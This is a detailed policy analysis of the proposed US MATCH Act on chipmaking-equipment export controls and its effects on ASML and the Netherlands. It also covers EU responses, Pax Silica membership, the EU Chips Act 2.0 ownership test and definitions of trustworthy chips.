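The bill as introduced named five Chinese chipmakers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion with the MATCH*, but the House committee narrowed the list. Freifeld of Reuters reported that the narrower text bars sales to SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC only for facilities that Washington already prohibits from using American tools.

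The table compares the Senate bill with the committee's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

| | Senate bill | House committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Immersion lithography | All machines, by name | By control number, apparently also all machines |
| Named chipmakers | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and their partners | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, where American controls already apply |
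| Servicing | Licence, with a policy of denial | Licence, with no policy of denial |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

### The deadline and the test for allies

If the president signed the act on 20 December 2026, allies would have until 19 May 2027 to comply under the Senate bill, or until 17 August under the House text. Officials could extend the deadline once, to mid-August or mid-October respectively, if the ally was already taking concrete steps to do so. Officials would also have to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling, such as the buying rush before the first Dutch order took effect in 2023.

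An ally would not have to copy American law. Both texts accept other policies with the "same practical effect". For the Netherlands, that would still mean four changes:

- listing the remaining immersion machines and any other equipment on the American list that Dutch companies make;
- presuming denial for Chinese buyers, where Dutch officials now judge each application on its merits;
- stopping sales of almost all equipment and parts to the factories covered;
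- requiring a licence to service machines in China.

A Dutch minister could make the first change by ministerial order and the second by changing licensing policy. The other two are harder, because the Netherlands has no end-user controls outside sanctions law, and its controls on services cover weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses but not the production of advanced chips. The Dutch and Japanese governments both controlled items outside the Wassenaar list in 2023, so CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* overstates the limits on their powers when it says they cannot. But it is probably right that they would need slow and difficult legislation to do everything the bill calls for.

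The United States would keep monitoring allies after they complied. Under the House text, American officials would have to reimpose US controls within 60 days of finding that an ally had materially weakened its rules, and they could consider the ally's licensing practice in making that finding. They would also have to certify each year that allied and American officials review servicing licences by the same standard. The Dutch government would still issue ASML's licences, but it could lose the power to decide if it approved one that the United States would have refused.

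### If an ally does not comply

The House and Senate versions of the MATCH Act differ in their defaults, although ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls them identical in substance. Under the Senate bill, the controls apply to an ally only after officials certify that diplomacy has failed and that further delay would materially harm American security. An administration that wanted to avoid a quarrel could argue that talks were continuing. The House text requires the Commerce Department to act unless officials certify that every supplier country has complied.

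The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said on 30 November that implementing the act "is a choice that the administration can make". That would be largely true of the Senate bill. The House text leaves the administration much less choice about whether to act, though it can still choose how.

BIS already has most of the powers it would need. It could extend its rule on foreign-made chipmaking equipment to ASML's machines by taking the Netherlands off the list of exempt countries. It could also restrict the American components used in them. The House text requires BIS to remind the heads of the companies concerned, in writing, of the penalties, which include up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation.

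Servicing is harder to restrict legally, because a visiting engineer might not bring anything American into the factory. The House text suggests relying partly on an existing ban on servicing goods involved in a violation of American export law. That ban does not easily apply to a machine that ASML delivered lawfully, so BIS might have to interpret its rules more broadly or write a new one.

### One repair visit

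Suppose SMIC bought an ASML NXT:1980i in 2021 for a factory that makes advanced chips, and the machine no longer aligns its patterns accurately. ASML wants to diagnose the fault from its headquarters in Veldhoven, send a Dutch engineer to realign the machine, and replace a specially designed part. The table shows which permissions ASML needs, assuming the Dutch government has missed the bill's deadline.

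| Task | Law in December 2026 | House text | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the fault remotely | None, unless ASML sends controlled technology | American licence | American licence, policy of denial |
| Realign the machine with tools already on site | None | American licence | American licence, policy of denial |
| Send the replacement part | Dutch licence | Prohibited | Prohibited |

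ASML would still need its Dutch licences. If the Netherlands had complied, the Dutch government would issue the servicing licence instead of the US government, at least while American officials were satisfied with its decisions.

According to Eastland, the final text follows the House version on servicing, so companies will need American permission but will not face an outright ban. This may be a smaller concession than it seems, because both earlier texts tell the Commerce Department to prohibit exports of almost all equipment and parts to these factories. If that provision survives, ASML might get permission to send an engineer but not the parts needed for the repair.

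The bill's countrywide control would also affect ordinary factories. If SMIC had put the same machine in a factory that makes simple chips for cars, the visit would still require a licence.

### The sponsors' case

The sponsors' best argument is that American engineers need a licence to work in an advanced Chinese chip factory, while Dutch and Japanese engineers mostly do not. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and change parts. It is hard to find a security reason for restricting American engineers more tightly than Dutch ones.

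American toolmakers lose business because of this difference. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, promises a "level playing field for U.S. and allied toolmakers" in The Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America’s chip making leadership*. ChinaTalk reports that allied companies earn as much as 25% of their income from servicing tools in China. That figure is too high for ASML, because IO+ puts the company's potential loss of service revenue in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, which is about 3% or 4% of its sales.

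Supporters also think controls would be most effective on lithography. IO+ quotes FDD Action, a Washington advocacy group that backs the bill, as calling DUV lithography "the single most controllable choke point" in China's AI supply chain. FDD Action's 2026 endorsement, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, presents the bill as closing the "allied gap" in American controls.

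A law would also bind future presidents, who could otherwise relax export controls without asking Congress. ChinaTalk describes the effect as nearly permanent. That is true of the Senate bill, which would stay in force until Congress repealed it, but the House text would lapse after five years.

### What a servicing ban would do

Forecasts of the effect range from a rapid collapse to a nuisance. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the tools would stop working within a year. IO+ earlier published a milder estimate that yields would fall after 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk itself doubts that the factories would halt.

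Its main reason is that most of the engineers are Chinese. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire local staff and subcontractors for their work in China, and fly in specialists only for certain jobs. If the companies had to leave, Chinese chipmakers could hire the same people at higher pay. American officials could punish ASML for sending an engineer, but they have little power over a former ASML employee in Shanghai who now works for SMIC.

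Parts would be a bigger problem. DUV machines periodically need new lasers, which usually come from Cymer, an American company owned by ASML, or Gigaphoton in Japan. A Chinese company, RSLaser, might be able to supply lasers instead, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. ChinaTalk acknowledges that nobody knows how well these substitutes would work. A gradual loss of output, worst in lithography, seems more likely than a sudden stop. The loss would depend more on whether Japan and the United States blocked parts than on who serviced the machines.

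The MATCH Act could also hurt buyers outside China. CXMT and YMTC depend heavily on ASML's equipment, and CSIS warns that cutting them off would raise memory prices further during a severe shortage. It reports that prices rose about 90% in the first quarter of 2026. The sponsors would presumably accept higher prices, since advanced memory is among the products they want to stop China from making.

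### Sales at risk and Chinese substitutes

ASML could lose much more than its service income. IO+ reports that up to $9 billion in Chinese sales is at risk. China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's total net sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), while CSIS puts the share at 27%. A $9 billion loss would therefore be nearly all of ASML's Chinese business.

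The loss would probably be smaller, because the bill names only immersion DUV machines, and ASML also sells simpler DUV machines to Chinese factories that make ordinary chips. ASML expects China's share of its sales to fall to about 20% in 2026, which would be about €6.5 billion if total sales stayed at their 2025 level.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. According to CSIS, China already introduced a rule in December 2025 that chip factories should buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese companies, a share it aims to reach by the end of the decade.

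China is closer to replacing foreign etching and deposition machines than foreign lithography machines. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the level that advanced chips require, though they may be slower and China could not quickly make enough of them to replace Tokyo Electron's. In lithography, domestic production meets only about 1% of China's needs, according to CSIS. Under a ban, Tokyo Electron might therefore permanently lose its Chinese customers within a few years, while ASML's would have no alternative supplier for much longer.

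Moolenaar told the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push the company out of the market anyway. The 50% rule supports him, since China adopted it four months before the bill was introduced. But by then, three years of allied controls had given China a good reason to want its own machines. CSIS instead sees China's dependence as a reason for the United States to sell it more critical technology, because the United States would lose its leverage if it stopped selling.

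Dassen and Moolenaar could both be right about what China will do and still disagree about the MATCH Act, partly because they may be considering different time spans. If advanced AI chips matter most in the next three or four years, slowing China's production now could be worth losing the market later, but if the competition lasts for decades, a Chinese equivalent of ASML would be a serious setback.

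### Machines for the Dutch, chips for Nvidia

European critics find it hard to accept this demand from a government that has licensed sales of AI chips to China. The Trump administration has allowed case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200, one generation older than its Blackwell processors. IO+ reports that Nvidia could sell advanced chips in China if it gave the US government a quarter of the proceeds. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under licence, but it still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and the surrounding region in the three months to October, according to Eastland.

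Supporters of the bill can reply that Congress did not grant those licences. The AI Overwatch Act, which leaders cleared for the same defence package, would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Selling China a chip also differs from selling it a machine, because an H200 can train models but cannot make more chips, while an immersion machine can print chips for many years. ASML's closest American counterpart is the toolmaker Lam Research, which already faces tighter rules than ASML does.

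This reply answers the charge of hypocrisy better than the charge of unequal treatment. The AI Overwatch Act, as described, would still let American officials decide case by case on sales of the H200, a powerful American chip, whereas the Dutch government would have to refuse almost all sales of immersion machines to Chinese companies.

### "Agreed, not imposed"

The Dutch government has tried to stop the bill altogether. "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed," the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing on 25 November.

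Five days later the Dutch took their case to a meeting of EU trade ministers, which the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined by video. Afterwards Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to The Straits Times' *EU urges US against move to restrict chip sales*. Sjoerdsma said there was significant support and agreement that this was a "European problem".

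France and Ireland backed the Netherlands, but Poland's deputy minister called on both sides to cooperate on China rather than threaten each other, according to UA.News' *EU backs Netherlands in dispute with US over ASML equipment maker*. The French minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that the EU would "have a response" if the act hurt European companies, but would not rush to take a position while Congress was still considering the bill.

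Germany also has a direct interest, because the German company Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines. The House text names optics and lasers among the components that American officials should consider controlling. If they controlled optics, Germany would become a supplier country with a deadline to meet.

Šefčovič also defended the EU's existing controls, insisting that there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026). This does not really answer the MATCH Act's sponsors, who object mainly to machines that ASML sold and serviced lawfully. Controls can prevent all smuggling and still allow sales that Washington considers too dangerous.

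His point about consent is stronger. The Netherlands has expanded its controls several times since 2023, usually after talks with Washington, and could explain each step to Beijing as its own decision. It could not do that if it acted to meet a deadline in an American statute. CSIS also doubts that BIS could conduct the negotiations the bill calls for, because many of the experts who handled earlier negotiations have left and the agency has cut back its contacts with foreign governments.

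Greer told the ministers that the initiative came from Congress and that he was willing to keep talking. ABC Color's *La UE pide a EE. UU. que no le imponga limitar exportaciones* (2026) reports that the discussion took place a week after Washington announced new tariffs on 14 economies, including the EU and Japan. Washington promised to respect the 15% ceiling in its 2025 trade deal with the EU. But the EU was trying to protect that deal while asking for a favour on chips, so threatening much in return was risky.

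### China's threats

China has called the bill "technological terrorism", and IO+ expects it to respond with further limits on raw materials. It could easily do so by letting its suspended rules on rare earths return on 10 January 2027, as they will unless China and the United States extend their truce. That date may fall only weeks after the defence act becomes law.

China has also prepared legal measures against companies. In April 2026 it combined its export controls and anti-sanctions rules in new regulations on supply chain security, according to CSIS. IO+ reports that under decrees adopted this year, foreign companies could face heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. If ASML had promised to maintain SMIC's machine until 2030 and then withdrew because of an American rule, China could punish it. CSIS adds that the Netherlands would be an easier target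 than the EU as a whole.

### What the Blocking Statute would require of ASML

The EU's Blocking Statute, Regulation 2271/96, forbids people and companies in the EU to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. The EU adopted it in 1996 to protect companies from American sanctions on trade with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The Commission can add laws to the annex unless Parliament or the Council objects. The MATCH Act could not be on the list in early December 2026 because it was not yet law.

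If the Commission listed the American rules that followed from the act, ASML's position in the SMIC case would change in several ways:

1. It would have to inform the Commission within 30 days of learning that the American rules affected its interests.
2. It could not cancel the engineer's visit because of the American rules, even if no American official had ordered it to.
3. It could ask the Commission for permission to comply, by showing that disobeying would seriously damage its own interests or those of the EU.
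4. It could go to court in the EU to recover losses that the American rules caused, from those responsible for them.
5. If it complied without permission, it could face a Dutch penalty.

ASML would have a strong case for permission. It depends on American suppliers and has large operations in the United States, including Cymer, so losing access to American technology could stop production for customers everywhere. In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that enforcing the ban might be disproportionate if it exposed a company to very large losses, but the court gave weight to whether the company had asked the Commission for permission.

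ASML could still stop the visits for commercial reasons, though it might have to prove in court that these were its real reasons. It would also have to obey Dutch export law, because the statute blocks only foreign law. If the Dutch government adopted matching controls, the statute would have no practical effect.

The statute would therefore give ASML little practical protection. European companies left Iran in large numbers after 2018, even though the EU had listed the American sanctions under it, because they valued the American market more than the Iranian one. Listing the MATCH Act would mainly be a political signal, and it would subject ASML to a third set of rules on top of the American and Chinese ones.

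### The Hague or Brussels

The episode has given the EU a larger role in speaking for the Netherlands. In 2023 the Dutch negotiated with Washington largely by themselves. In November 2026 a Dutch minister described a threat to a Dutch company as a European problem, and the commissioner put the case to Greer, the American trade representative. The Dutch had good reason to want this, because Greer needs the EU's cooperation on tariffs and the Netherlands has no trade policy of its own to bargain with.

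Dutch officials still have the legal authority to decide on ASML's export licences, and the Commission could not offer the United States a tighter licensing policy, or refuse one, on the Dutch government's behalf. The bill also treats each supplier country separately. If the Netherlands complied and Germany did not, the United States could in principle exempt Dutch exports and control German ones.

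If the Dutch government does lose authority over export controls, more of it may go to Washington than to Brussels. Under the bill, either the Dutch would apply the American standard or BIS would. The demand to restrict servicing could still shift some power to the EU, because controls on engineers and named Chinese factories go beyond what existing Dutch export law readily allows. The Dutch might need a revised Dual-Use Regulation or EU sanctions, which require the consent of all 27 governments. Neither could easily be in place within 240 days.

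### Whether an ally's pressure is coercion

The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument defines coercion broadly, as the use or threat of trade or investment measures to change a government's choice, and makes no exception for allies.

Once enacted, the MATCH Act would fit much of this definition. American control over ASML's exports would clearly affect trade. Purpose is normally the hardest element to prove, but Congress has written it into the bill, which tells officials to get allied governments to adopt particular controls and sets out what will happen if they do not. Deciding which exports endanger national security is also a very clear example of a sovereign choice.

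The United States would have a serious defence. The EU must consider whether the other country has a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, and the EU shares the US concern about military AI. It must also consider whether that country first tried in good faith to settle the matter, and the bill requires months of diplomacy. The Dutch could answer that a deadline and only one acceptable result leave little room for negotiation.

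Washington could also point out that the MATCH Act threatens only the trade in dispute, since the United States would impose roughly the same controls it had asked the Dutch to adopt. China, by contrast, hurt carmakers by stopping exports from Nexperia's plants in order to change a decision about the company's management. The American threat is more proportionate than tariffs on unrelated Dutch goods would be, but it interferes more directly with the Dutch decision because the United States would make that decision itself.

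The act would probably meet the legal definition of coercion, especially if its final wording keeps the automatic controls in the House text. The case is weaker while the bill is still before Congress, because the American government has not yet threatened anything and the White House opposed the proposal. Even if the definition is met, the EU might never make a finding of coercion. A qualified majority of governments would have to accuse their main military ally, and the Commission chose to negotiate even when the dispute was about Greenland.

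## Trusted partners in Pax Silica and the EU Chips Act proposal

In June 2026, while campaigning against the MATCH Act, the Dutch government joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that want to build the AI supply chain with partners they trust. Earlier that month, the European Commission had proposed its own test for foreign chip companies in a bill usually called the Chips Act 2.0. Neither Pax Silica nor the bill is an export control, but both try to define whom to trust, which a joint export regime would also have to do when deciding which countries its members can supply freely.

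### What Pax Silica's members have signed

The US State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 with a short declaration, which appears in full in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*. The signatories intend to:

- work together on every stage of the supply chain, from refining minerals to building AI models;
- reduce "coercive dependencies" and give trusted partners access to the newest AI technology;
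- respond to dumping and state-backed overcapacity, and cooperate on investment security;
- coordinate how they enforce their own policies for keeping sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern";
- build data centres and networks that such countries do not control.

The declaration does not define "trusted partner" or "country of concern," and it does not name China. It cites President Trump's call for the United States to lead a new era of economic diplomacy.

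A softer version of the *Pax Silica Declaration*, on the Lithuanian government's website, does not mention Trump or the countries of concern, and replaces "coercive" dependencies with "excessive" ones. The Commission and the Dutch government did not say in their announcements which version they had signed. The softer version may now be standard, because ten members repeated parts of it in November 2026.

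ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a Washington think tank, counts seven signatories at the launch and 25 by August 2026. The Netherlands attended the launch without signing, though some early reports listed it among the first signatories. Three other EU countries signed before the EU did, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*. Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence* also lists Italy as a member. The table shows when the main members joined.

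| Date | Signatories |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates (UAE) |
| February 2026 | India |
| By early June 2026 | Finland, Greece, Sweden |
| By late June 2026 | Germany, the Netherlands (24 June), the European Union |
| Late June 2026, as announced by Washington | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama |
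| By August 2026 | Italy, Philippines |

Taiwan has not signed the Pax Silica declaration and is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions* describes it as a "participating non-signatory" that endorsed the declaration in a joint statement with the United States.

The declaration does not bind members on export controls, and neither version contains the term. The closest passage concerns the enforcement of members' "respective policies", which leaves each government's existing policy in place.

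Ten members went a little further on 15 November 2026, when they signed a second declaration in San Francisco. They were the ten that had joined by February, so neither the EU nor any of its member states signed. According to the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the declaration defines sensitive technologies as goods, materials and know-how essential to AI supply chains that hostile actors could use to gain a military or intelligence advantage, or "undue economic leverage". This definition would cover gallium as well as AI processors, so it goes well beyond the military case for chip controls. The ten also plan working groups on five subjects, including supply chain cooperation and security, but none is specifically about export controls.

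### How the EU joined

France delayed the EU's membership of Pax Silica for more than two months. On 27 March 2026, France was the only country that would have voted against letting the Commission negotiate, according to Agence Europe's *Semiconductors*. The Next Web reports that France saw the alliance as an attempt to colonise Europe. The French government and several others also asked whether joining could limit the EU's freedom over export controls and investment screening, while Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour (Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*).

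In a written statement to the Council, the Commission answered that the declaration was "not legally binding" and promised that joining would not affect export controls under the Dual-Use Regulation, as Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join* reports. National ambassadors approved the plan without discussion on 3 June (Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026)). A senior Commission official then travelled to Washington on 23 June to sign, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026).

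The Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration on behalf of the EU (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Because member states still issue their own export licences, a state that has not signed for itself is part of Pax Silica for trade policy but arguably not for licensing.

The Commission also joined on the understanding that the EU's 2025 trade deal with Washington guaranteed access to advanced chips, and it planned to ask for confirmation that this meant no export restrictions. But since November, European data centres have needed American permission to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers, so the EU's access is not entirely unrestricted.

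### Why the Dutch signed

The Dutch government gives mostly economic reasons for joining Pax Silica in *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance and boosts cooperation on AI* (2026). It expects more financing for AI, more high-tech jobs and a more resilient supply chain, and it hopes to keep the country's leading role in the chip industry.

The Pax Silica declaration, which the Netherlands has joined, imposes no financial obligations, according to IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026), although the United States has set up a $250 million fund for infrastructure and minerals. Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, lobbied against the MATCH Act on the same trip, including in a meeting with the American commerce secretary.

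These two positions can be reconciled because Pax Silica leaves the Dutch government free to decide on ASML's licences, while the MATCH Act would take away much of that freedom. Signing also let Sjoerdsma argue against American pressure as a partner who had just shown goodwill. Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win* calls the signature a big strategic win for the American initiative, mainly because of ASML.

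Despite the goodwill, the Netherlands has not received an exemption from the MATCH Act. Japan would face the same deadline, even though it has belonged to Pax Silica since the first day.

### The EU's test of ownership

The Chips Act 2.0 would determine which companies get public support, faster permits and some preference in public contracts. Under the 2023 law it would replace, eligibility for support did not depend on who owned a factory. Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne notes that TSMC's plant in Dresden was as eligible as a European company's. In *The Architecture of Trusted Partner Alignment* (2026), he argues that the new proposal turns the idea of a trusted partner into law without using the phrase.

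The central term in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) is the "domestic undertaking". Despite the name, such a company need not be European or even have its seat in the EU. What matters is where the company that owns and controls it comes from. Ownership means at least 50% of the company or a majority interest, and control means decisive influence over its strategy. The owner must come from one of these places:

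- an EU member state;
- a country or territory that has a free trade agreement, a customs union or a "strategic partnership on semiconductors" with the EU;
- a signatory of the World Trade Organization's (WTO) Agreement on Government Procurement, whose members open many public contracts to one another's companies.

The third route admits companies from the United States, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Israel and the United Kingdom. Mainland China has been negotiating to join the agreement since 2007 but has not yet joined.

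Only domestic undertakings could carry out "strategic projects", run a "European semiconductor technology initiative" (a status for projects that bring some innovation in chipmaking to the EU), or join a planned platform for warning companies about coming shortages. Governments would have to decide on permits for these projects and initiatives within 12 months.

### Foreign obligations and crisis orders

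An initiative would need acceptable ownership and an assurance from its operator that it is not subject to any foreign country's "public service obligations" that could stop it from meeting its duties to the EU in a crisis. Duchâtel describes this assurance as a general commitment for factories of domestic undertakings, but the proposal requires it only of companies seeking the special status.

The most important of those duties is to accept crisis orders, which would work as follows:

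1. The Commission finds a serious shortage that prevents the supply or repair of essential products for critical sectors, such as energy or health.
2. It proposes a crisis stage, and the Council activates it by qualified majority for up to 12 months, with the option to extend it.
3. As a last resort, the Commission orders an initiative or strategic project to put a particular customer first, at a fair price.
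4. The factory postpones its other orders. It owes those customers no damages for delays that the order made necessary.

The Commission could not issue the order if the factory was unable to fill it or would suffer unreasonable hardship by doing so. It could also give such orders to other companies that had agreed to accept them in return for public money.

The Commission cites Nexperia as one of the reasons for the bill, but a crisis order would have done little in that dispute. Even if the order had given a carmaker priority for wafers from Hamburg, the carmaker would still have needed a plant in Dongguan to package them and China to allow the export of the finished chips.

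### A weak preference in public contracts

A year after the law took effect, a rail operator buying signalling equipment, for example, could ask bidders to declare where their chips come from, what proportion of their suppliers are domestic businesses, and whether they have a second source. It could then favour bidders with safer supplies, but under the proposal this preference must be "ancillary and non-decisive" in awarding the contract.

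If the Commission found a persistent supply risk, it could make the declaration compulsory for certain equipment, but the operator could still ignore the requirement if no suitable bidder came forward or the cost was disproportionate. The operator could presume the cost was disproportionate if the difference exceeded 25% of the tender's value.

The Commission would have a stronger power over whole sectors that it considered prone to shortages. If one of these sectors did not follow its recommendations, the Commission could require companies to hold stocks or buy particular chips from more than one source.

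### Three companies

Suppose TSMC, Intel and Nexperia each planned an innovative production line in the EU and applied for the special status.

TSMC owns 70% of the joint venture behind its Dresden plant, and three European companies own the rest. Taiwan signed the procurement agreement as a separate customs territory, so the plant passes the ownership test. Duchâtel also concludes that Taiwanese companies qualify.

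TSMC itself is harder to classify because no single company owns half of its shares. The same is true of ASML, Europe's most valuable chip company. A literal reading of the definition requires a domestic undertaking to have such an owner, so ASML would not qualify. The Commission is very unlikely to have intended this, and officials would presumably look at where the parent company is established.

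Intel's Irish factory also passes the ownership test, because the United States signed the agreement. The assurance about foreign obligations is harder to give, because the American Defense Production Act allows the US government to make companies put defence orders first. If Washington tried to apply the act to Intel's Irish output during a shortage, two governments might demand the same chips. The proposal partly provides for this, since Intel would have to tell the Commission about the American order and the Commission could issue a competing one.

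Whether American export controls also count depends on the phrase "public service obligations", which the proposal does not define. It would normally mean a duty to supply someone, whereas an export control forbids supply. But in the preamble the Commission expresses concern about foreign rules that limit a project's ability to "use or re-export the final product", which sounds very much like the foreign direct product rule. If the Commission read the phrase broadly enough to cover that rule, TSMC's plant would have the same problem as Intel's, since almost every advanced factory uses American tools. The Commission would then have to turn down the projects it most wants to attract. A narrow reading seems more likely, but it would leave the EU with little protection against American export law.

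Nexperia would probably fail the test, which requires acceptable ownership as well as control. An Amsterdam court has transferred the voting rights to an administrator, so control is in Dutch hands for now, but Wingtech still owns the company.

The result is less certain if a Chinese group holds its European factory through another company. Hong Kong signed the procurement agreement separately from mainland China, so a Hong Kong parent would satisfy the wording. A Luxembourg holding company might also satisfy it, because the proposal defines a "Union undertaking" as one established under the laws of a member state. The Commission writes in the preamble that control can be indirect, which would let officials consider the ultimate owner in both cases. But the definition does not mention the ultimate owner, and a company refused the status could challenge the refusal in court on that ground.

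The draft also has some clear cross-referencing errors. The rule on foreign obligations cites the article on joint purchasing instead of the one on crisis orders, and the definition of a domestic undertaking cites the wrong article for chip partnerships. The legislators will presumably correct these.

### The stricter test for cloud companies

The Commission published a second bill on the same day, the Cloud and AI Development Act. It has four levels of assurance for cloud services that public bodies buy, and the top two cover sensitive work such as defence and intelligence. A provider under foreign control could normally reach those levels only if its home country was an "associated third country". Duchâtel lists six conditions, all of which the country must meet:

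1. The Commission has decided that it protects personal data adequately.
2. Its laws do not let the government compel access to non-personal data.
3. Its government cannot order a provider to degrade or interrupt a service.
4. It has no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology and services.
5. It does not put up barriers to European cloud companies.
6. It opens its public contracts to them.

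China would fail several of these. The United States would probably fail the second, because its CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that American companies store abroad. The fourth could also count against the United States if the Commission decided that controls on AI chips impede the supply of advanced technology.

American companies would still keep most of their business. They have more than 70% of the European cloud market, and most public spending on cloud services falls in the two lower levels. Duchâtel adds that they might reach the higher levels through structurally independent European subsidiaries.

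The two bills would produce different lists of trusted partners. Taiwanese chipmakers count as domestic, but Taiwanese cloud companies would fail the first condition because Taiwan had no adequacy decision on personal data when the Commission made its proposals.

Parliament and the Council must still agree on each bill before it becomes law, and Duchâtel expects both institutions to seek significant changes. The first Chips Act took about 19 months from proposal to entry into force, and a similar pace would bring the new one into force around the start of 2028. Funding for strategic projects also depends on the EU's next long-term budget. When Duchâtel wrote in June 2026, the Commission had not named any associated countries or concluded any chip partnerships.

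### Using either as an export list

Pax Silica and the Chips Act proposal agree on Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom but differ on several other places.

| Place | Pax Silica | Do its companies count as domestic in the EU proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Endorsed, not signed | Yes |
| Qatar and the UAE | Signed | Only with a trade agreement or chip partnership |
| United States | Founder | Yes, but American law could cost a project its special status |
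| Hong Kong | No | Yes, on a literal reading |
| Mainland China | No | No |

The two approaches differ mostly because Washington and the Commission have different fears. Washington worries about dependence on China and chooses partners willing to align with it politically. It has published no test that a country must pass. The Commission worries about any foreign government that could interrupt Europe's supplies, including the American one. Its criteria are public, so a country can see what it would need to change to qualify.

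Using Pax Silica as a list for licence-free exports would be risky, because a country can sign without any chip controls or enough customs officers to enforce them. Kazakhstan, which the United States announced as a member in June, is in a customs union with Russia. The United States itself does not rely on the list. Four days after Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration, BIS began to require licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore.

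The EU's criteria would be no better at identifying countries where exported chips will stay. Joining the procurement agreement shows only that a country opens public contracts to foreigners. Armenia, for instance, has signed it but is in a customs union with Kazakhstan and Russia. Hong Kong would be an even worse choice because goods move so easily from there to the mainland.

The Commission proposes to consider export controls when it chooses countries for chip partnerships, mainly as a reason for caution. A board of national officials would assess whether a country's controls could cut off technology that European companies need or restrict exports of goods made in the EU. A Japanese ban on selling etching machines to China would not normally do either, but a Japanese copy of the foreign direct product rule could do both. The EU's approach is therefore compatible with a joint regime in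 which each member controls its own exports, but much less compatible with one in which a member can control other members' exports.

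## Could shared criteria for trustworthy chips support a joint export regime?

Governments could also set conditions for the chip rather than for the country or company that buys it. If a chip had a built-in way to verify that it was still in the data centre it was sold to, the exporting government could rely less on the buyer's word and on foreign customs officers. Policymakers often call such chips "trusted" or "trustworthy", but they also use these terms for chips that resist hacking and for chips made without a rival state's involvement.

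### Three meanings of a trustworthy chip

A chip can be trustworthy because it is secure against tampering, so an attacker cannot read its secrets or change how it works. The best-known standard, ISO/IEC 11889, was first published in 2009 and describes the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small processor that stores cryptographic keys and can record which software a computer started with. A buyer can look for a security certificate to find out whether a particular product resists attack. Under EUCC, an EU scheme in use since February 2025, an accredited laboratory tests a product against its maker's security claims, using the international Common Criteria method.

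A chip can also be trustworthy because it comes from a known supply chain. The US Defense Department started its Trusted Foundry Program in 2003 and later made it part of a wider Trusted Supplier Program. By early 2024 that programme had accredited 82 suppliers, 16 of them for foundry services, according to CSIS's *Trusted Chips*. The programme approves companies for defence work, where buyers can afford to pay more for security.

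Congress took the opposite approach in Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for 2023, which lists chipmakers to avoid. A rule proposed in February 2026 would bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC, including off-the-shelf products, according to National Law Review's *Decoupling from Chinese Chips*.

The third meaning of "trustworthy" is that a chip can show where it is. No international standard for this is in general use. The nearest thing to a programme is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install to monitor their processors and that can also estimate where the processors are.

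| Meaning | Standard or programme | What it verifies | What an export control office still would not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure against tampering | ISO/IEC 11889; EUCC certificates | The design follows a standard, or the product passed a security test | Where the chip is and who uses it |
| Known supply chain | Trusted Supplier Program; Section 5949 | Approved companies made it, or banned ones did not | Where the chip went after the sale |
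| Verifiable location | Fleet Intelligence | The chip's approximate position | Who uses the chip, and for what |

### Schumacher's objection

Andreas Schumacher, who wrote *Trusted Chips* as a visiting fellow at CSIS, thinks governments should not try to agree on a definition of trusted chips. Trusted supply is about the chips coming into a country rather than those going out, which export controls cover. A secure processor from an approved American factory would be just as useful to the Chinese armed forces as to the Pentagon, so certifying its quality is no reason to allow its export.

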